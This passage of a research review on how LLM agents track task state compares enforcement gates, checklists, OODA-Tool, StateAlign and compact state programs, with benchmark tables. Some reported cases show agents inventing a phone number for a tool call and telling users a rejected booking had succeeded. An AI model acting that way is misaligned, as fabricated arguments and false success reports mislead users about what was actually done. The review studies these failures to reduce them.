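An accurate checklist helps a model much less than a directive does when the model answers without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 trap turns to find out why. Qwen3 235B repeated the finished step in 21% of replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist and 1% with the directive. In most of the repeats they examined, the model never mentioned that the step was done. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and booked the work again, as if the request were new. Erasing the model's earlier booking message raised the repeat rate to 79%, so the model seems to rely heavily on what it wrote before.

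That may explain why a record kept by the model did better than the exact checklist. When Qwen3 235B had to write its own status list, it succeeded in 70% of projects, even though nobody checked the list. The advantage is less certain under a more lenient scoring rule, which doesn't count a booking code as a booking when the model quotes it in a refusal. Under that rule, the directive gate reaches 90% and no longer differs significantly from the enforcement gate for this model.

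The enforcement gate's 98% score is also weak evidence about the model, because a trivial program that books whatever the user mentions would score 99% behind the same gate. The score mostly measures whether the record is right.

Reasoning narrows the differences, and in the ten-step projects none of the gaps between neighbouring conditions is significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, used reasoning and only the raw transcript to complete all 32 test projects when the plan stated that each step happens once, but it completed only 16 when the plan left that sentence out. Developers with a strong reasoning model should probably fix unclear instructions before they build a gate.

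The position of an instruction also affects success. Moving the directive from the user's message to the system prompt cut Qwen3 235B's success rate from 84% to 39%.

### When the software misunderstands the request

Both gates depend on the matcher. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having another model reword the user's requests, then by adding requests that could refer to either of two steps. The table shows results for Qwen3 235B without reasoning on 64 projects of 15 steps each.

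| Condition | Standard wording | Reworded | Reworded, with ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 41% | 50% | 31% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% | 31% |
| Directive gate | 92% | 58% | 45% |
| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% | 50% |

For the same model, enforcement raises success from 41% to 100% with standard wording but only from 31% to 50% with the hardest wording.

Rewording the requests reduced the matcher's accuracy from 100% to about 98%. Nearly all its mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", a rewording of "place the main equipment order". The matcher confused this with a neighbouring step, so the software reported that the work was already done or blocked, and the agent therefore skipped a step the user wanted. When given only the transcript, the agent interpreted the same phrase correctly. Each project has 19 such requests, so even a small error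 rate can spoil many projects.

Ambiguous requests cause a different failure. When a request could refer to either of two permitted steps, the agent should ask which one the user means, but the enforcement gate accepts either since both are permitted. Agents booked a step in response to 32 of 111 ambiguous requests with this gate and 31 with the raw transcript. Similarly, checking area and price doesn't identify which of two cheap hotels in the south the user meant.

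### Errors and costs of an external record

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the enforcement gate's record. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with between six and seven. Wrongly marking a step as done was the worst error, and all 12 projects where it was the only error failed. Most of the damage came from the agent obeying a wrong instruction, which leaves no rejected call for a developer to notice.

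Rebuilding the list of finished steps from a log of accepted bookings would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors changed. For the hotel, that means checking the reservations table before telling the agent that the booking exists.

An agent's reply can also mislead the user when the software rejects an action. With Qwen3.6 35B, 70 of 86 rejected bookings came with a reply that read as if the booking had succeeded, because the agent received the rejection only on the next turn. When the software reported the rejection immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the 89 rejected bookings came with such a reply.

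Keeping the state outside the model adds less text than it might seem. The checklist used 34% to 58% more tokens than the transcript because old copies stayed in the conversation. The gates used no more tokens than the transcript, even with a generous allowance for their 16 to 21 matcher calls per project. Agents answered instructions briefly, which shortened every later prompt.

The harder requirement is deciding in advance what the record contains. In these tests, a model built the record from a plan that listed every step and its prerequisites in a fixed format. Even so, Qwen3 235B got 9% to 19% of the changes to prerequisites wrong after a cancellation. The record also tracks only whether a step may run, not slot values such as the area, so a booking gate would need further rules to connect a hotel's name to what the user currently wants.

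### Where enforcement pays

The conditions ranked in the same order when Qwen3 235B called real tools instead of writing booking codes. Its success rate was 34% with the transcript and 62%, 96% and 98% in the other conditions.

Zhang and colleagues compiled the written policy for the airline tasks of τ²-bench into a gate that blocked every write that broke the compiled rules. The gate raised Qwen3 235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the model the state without enforcing the rules raised it to 52%, so enforcement may have added little to the success rate. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6 35B, which rarely attempted writes that broke the rules.

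Enforcement lowered Qwen3.6 35B's score on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when to act on an earlier intention. The model scored 63% with the transcript and 72% with a checklist, but 55% when code enforced the matcher's judgement. The code rejected about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. Code should therefore enforce conditions it can check, such as whether a reservation exists, and leave questions of interpretation to the model or the user.

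### OODA-Tool's four stages

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, make the model write the state itself, in a fixed format, before each action. Their system, OODA-Tool, takes its name from the observe, orient, decide and act cycle in military planning. In the hotel booking, its stages would work as follows:

1. Observe records the current values and where they came from, such as area=south from the user's fourth message, and marks "north" as replaced.
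2. Orient judges whether the agent can act. If the user hasn't given an arrival day, it chooses to ask.
3. Decide selects the tool, or several tools and their order, but leaves the argument values open.
4. Act fills in the values, or writes the question to the user.

Ordinary code checks the result of each stage. For example, Decide can't select a booking if Orient has chosen to ask.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on ToolDial conversations labelled with a correct output for each of the four stages. In the full version, each stage has its own small set of added parameters. A simpler version writes all four outputs in one pass. The table compares both versions with a model trained to write the call directly and with α-UMi, an earlier system that splits the work between a planner, a caller and a summariser. A turn with a tool call counts as a success if the model calls the right tool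 with exactly the right arguments.

| Model | Direct call | α-UMi | OODA-Tool, one pass | OODA-Tool, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78.2% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.3% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

The one-pass version achieves just over 80% of the gain over direct calls at all three sizes, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to write out the state before acting rather than from running four separate stages. With the 1.7B model, the full version took 2.36 times as long as a direct call, so the one-pass version may be the better trade-off. The lead over α-UMi is only one to two points.

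In the ablations, Guo and colleagues removed one part of the full system at a time and tested it on 1,250 turns.

| Version | All turns | Turns with missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| One set of added parameters for all stages | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Free text instead of fixed fields | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Later stages can't see the conversation | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Decide and Act merged | 79.5% | 73.0% |
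| No Orient stage | 77.6% | 66.0% |

The largest loss came from removing the judgement about whether to act, especially when information was missing. Hiding the conversation from the later stages lowered performance by only 3.5 points, so the written state held most of the information they needed.

A model can write down the correct state and still make a wrong call. On turns where the model had recorded the state correctly and chosen the right kind of response, its final action contradicted that state 3.9% of the time. Merging the Decide and Act steps raised this to 10.7%. On a sample selected for rare errors, OODA-Tool reduced outdated or unsupported arguments from 7.5% to 1.5%.

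### StateAlign and its paired conversations

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to act on what it had already detected. When a required value was missing, 95% of Qwen3 8B's responses mentioned the gap, but only 65% included a request to the user for the value. In one case the model's reasoning ended with a decision to ask for a phone number, but it then called the tool with the invented number +1234567890.

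The training examples include pairs of conversations that differ in one condition. In the hotel booking, for instance, the user might have said Friday in one version, so the agent should book, while in the other nobody has mentioned a day, so the agent should ask which day. Other examples require the agent to look up a value, decline an impossible request or stop because the task is finished. Of the roughly 30,000 examples, 55% are paired.

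The first training signal is a reward for the result. For a task that requires a call, a successful attempt earns

$$R = \gamma^{k-1}\,\alpha\,c$$

Here $k$ is the step at which the agent makes the call, and $\gamma = 0.8$, so later calls earn less. The factor $\alpha$ is 1, or 0.5 if the agent made unnecessary calls. The factor $c$ is 1 if the agent then continues or stops correctly, and 0 otherwise. An agent that asks for the day and then books correctly earns 0.8, while one that calls book_hotel before it has the day earns 0. Training compares several attempts at the same task and favours those with higher rewards.

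The other signal scores each token $y_t$ of the model's reasoning and actions. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_0$, calculates how likely the token is in each version of the conversation:

$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{day missing}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{day given})$$

Both versions also include an example of the right behaviour, which the model being trained never sees. The software limits each score to between −1 and 1. If the day is missing, "I should ask which day" should score above zero and "the user wants Friday" below it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A single response can contain both sentences, and a reward for the final result would give both the same score.

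The table gives accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, followed by the rate of tool hallucination when no tool is available.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Result reward only | Both signals | Hallucination: untrained | Result reward only | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 39.8% | 46.9% | 48.3% | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.5% | 53.0% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
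| Qwen3 14B | 47.6% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

The result reward produced most of the gain in accuracy but increased hallucination at every model size. Adding the paired signal brought hallucination below the untrained level. However, much of the improvement came from the training examples. A simpler one-step reward on the same examples gave Qwen3 8B a hallucination rate of 55.6%, as good as the full method, and an accuracy of 51.9%. With the original, unedited data, the same reward gave a hallucination rate of 63.3% and an accuracy of 47.2%.

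Among responses that identified a missing value, the share that requested it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%. When the reasoning concluded that the model should wait, the model still made the call in 4.5% of cases, down from 17.4%. The gains are useful, but the models have only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models still hallucinate tools about half the time in this test.

The BFCL scores also cast doubt on how widely OODA-Tool's training applies. Its 8B version scored 1.55% on the multi-turn tasks, while Lu and colleagues measured 45.5% for Qwen3 8B with no extra training. The set-ups differ, and Guo and colleagues turned off reasoning, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on ToolDial taught a narrow skill.

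### A refresh with the information removed

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested whether agents do better after a reminder of the current state because they needed the information. They ran Qwen3 14B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A quarter of the way through each task, the software replaced the agent's current observation with the one from two actions earlier. Four actions later, it continued the same run in several ways. In one, it did not intervene again. In another, it gave the agent a full refresh, an extra look around with the result added to the conversation. In a third, it carried out the same look but hid the result from the agent.

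| Comparison on the same 65 tasks | Difference in success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh, compared with none | +13.8 | 4.6 to 23.1 |
| Refresh with hidden content, compared with none | +10.8 | 1.5 to 20.0 |
| Full refresh, compared with hidden content | +3.1 | −4.6 to 10.8 |

With the full refresh, the agent completed ten tasks it would otherwise have failed, and with the empty refresh it completed eight of those ten. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the restored information, though it isn't clear what. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan, without the extra look, raised success by only 1.5 points on a nearly identical set of tasks.

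The result doesn't show that the information is worthless. The last interval is wide enough that the information could account for most of the gain or none of it. The agent had also taken four actions since the outdated observation, and it may already have learned from their results much of what the refresh would have added.

Studies that restate the state for the model need the same control. FuncBenchGen's list helped GPT-5, but nobody compared it with an equally long list with the values blanked out. The checklist results also lack this comparison. The evidence for the gates is stronger. Success collapsed when Zhang and colleagues put false information in the record, so its content clearly mattered.

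An immediate refresh can also do harm, and it caused six failures in 93 tasks that the agent would have completed with correct observations. In the booking, repeating find_hotel before every reply could similarly distract an agent that already has the right hotel. Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to decide when to refresh, which raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs. It did slightly better than a simpler program that only looks for suspicious observations, but the difference could be due to chance.

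### How little an agent has to carry

Most of these methods add a record to the conversation. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the conversation with one. After each step, a short Python program $\phi$ computes the new state from the previous state, the latest observation $o_t$ and the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$:

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

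The agent then sees only the task and $s_t$. For each type of task, a language model proposes and combines candidate programs, and the software tests them by running the agent. A candidate qualifies if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate and reads less text than with a simple starting program. The table shows six of the ten task types, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The first three are from ALFWorld and the others from ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments.

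| Task type | Full history: success | Tokens per step | Compact state: success | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100% | 281 | 96% | 82 |
| Heat and place | 74% | 555 | 85% | 172 |
| Two objects | 90% | 430 | 86% | 402 |
| Classification | 50% | 395 | 44% | 169 |
| Genetics | 67% | 401 | 83% | 247 |
| Forces | 42% | 394 | 75% | 412 |

Each success rate comes from 12 to 47 tasks, so single rows are noisy. The agent with its full history scored anywhere from 42% to 92% on the forces tasks, depending on the run. Over all ten task types and three runs, the compact state changed success by +1.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +5.3. The savings ranged from almost nothing to 71%, depending on the task type. For the two-objects and forces tasks, the search found little better than keeping a stretch of recent history.

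For picking up and placing an object, the program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, where the object is, whether the agent is holding it and the current phase of the task. Hiding a group of fields significantly lowered success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 points. The compact states also beat an equally long piece of recent history by 10.0 points.

A compact state for the hotel booking could hold the five slots, the latest search results and any reservation number. The word "north" would disappear from the agent's input at turn 4, so the agent could no longer confuse it with "south". A program can follow events in ALFWorld by matching fixed phrases such as "you arrive at", but hotel guests don't speak in fixed phrases. A request to be "a bit nearer the river" would need a language model to interpret it, which would bring back the tracking errors that the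 state was meant to prevent.
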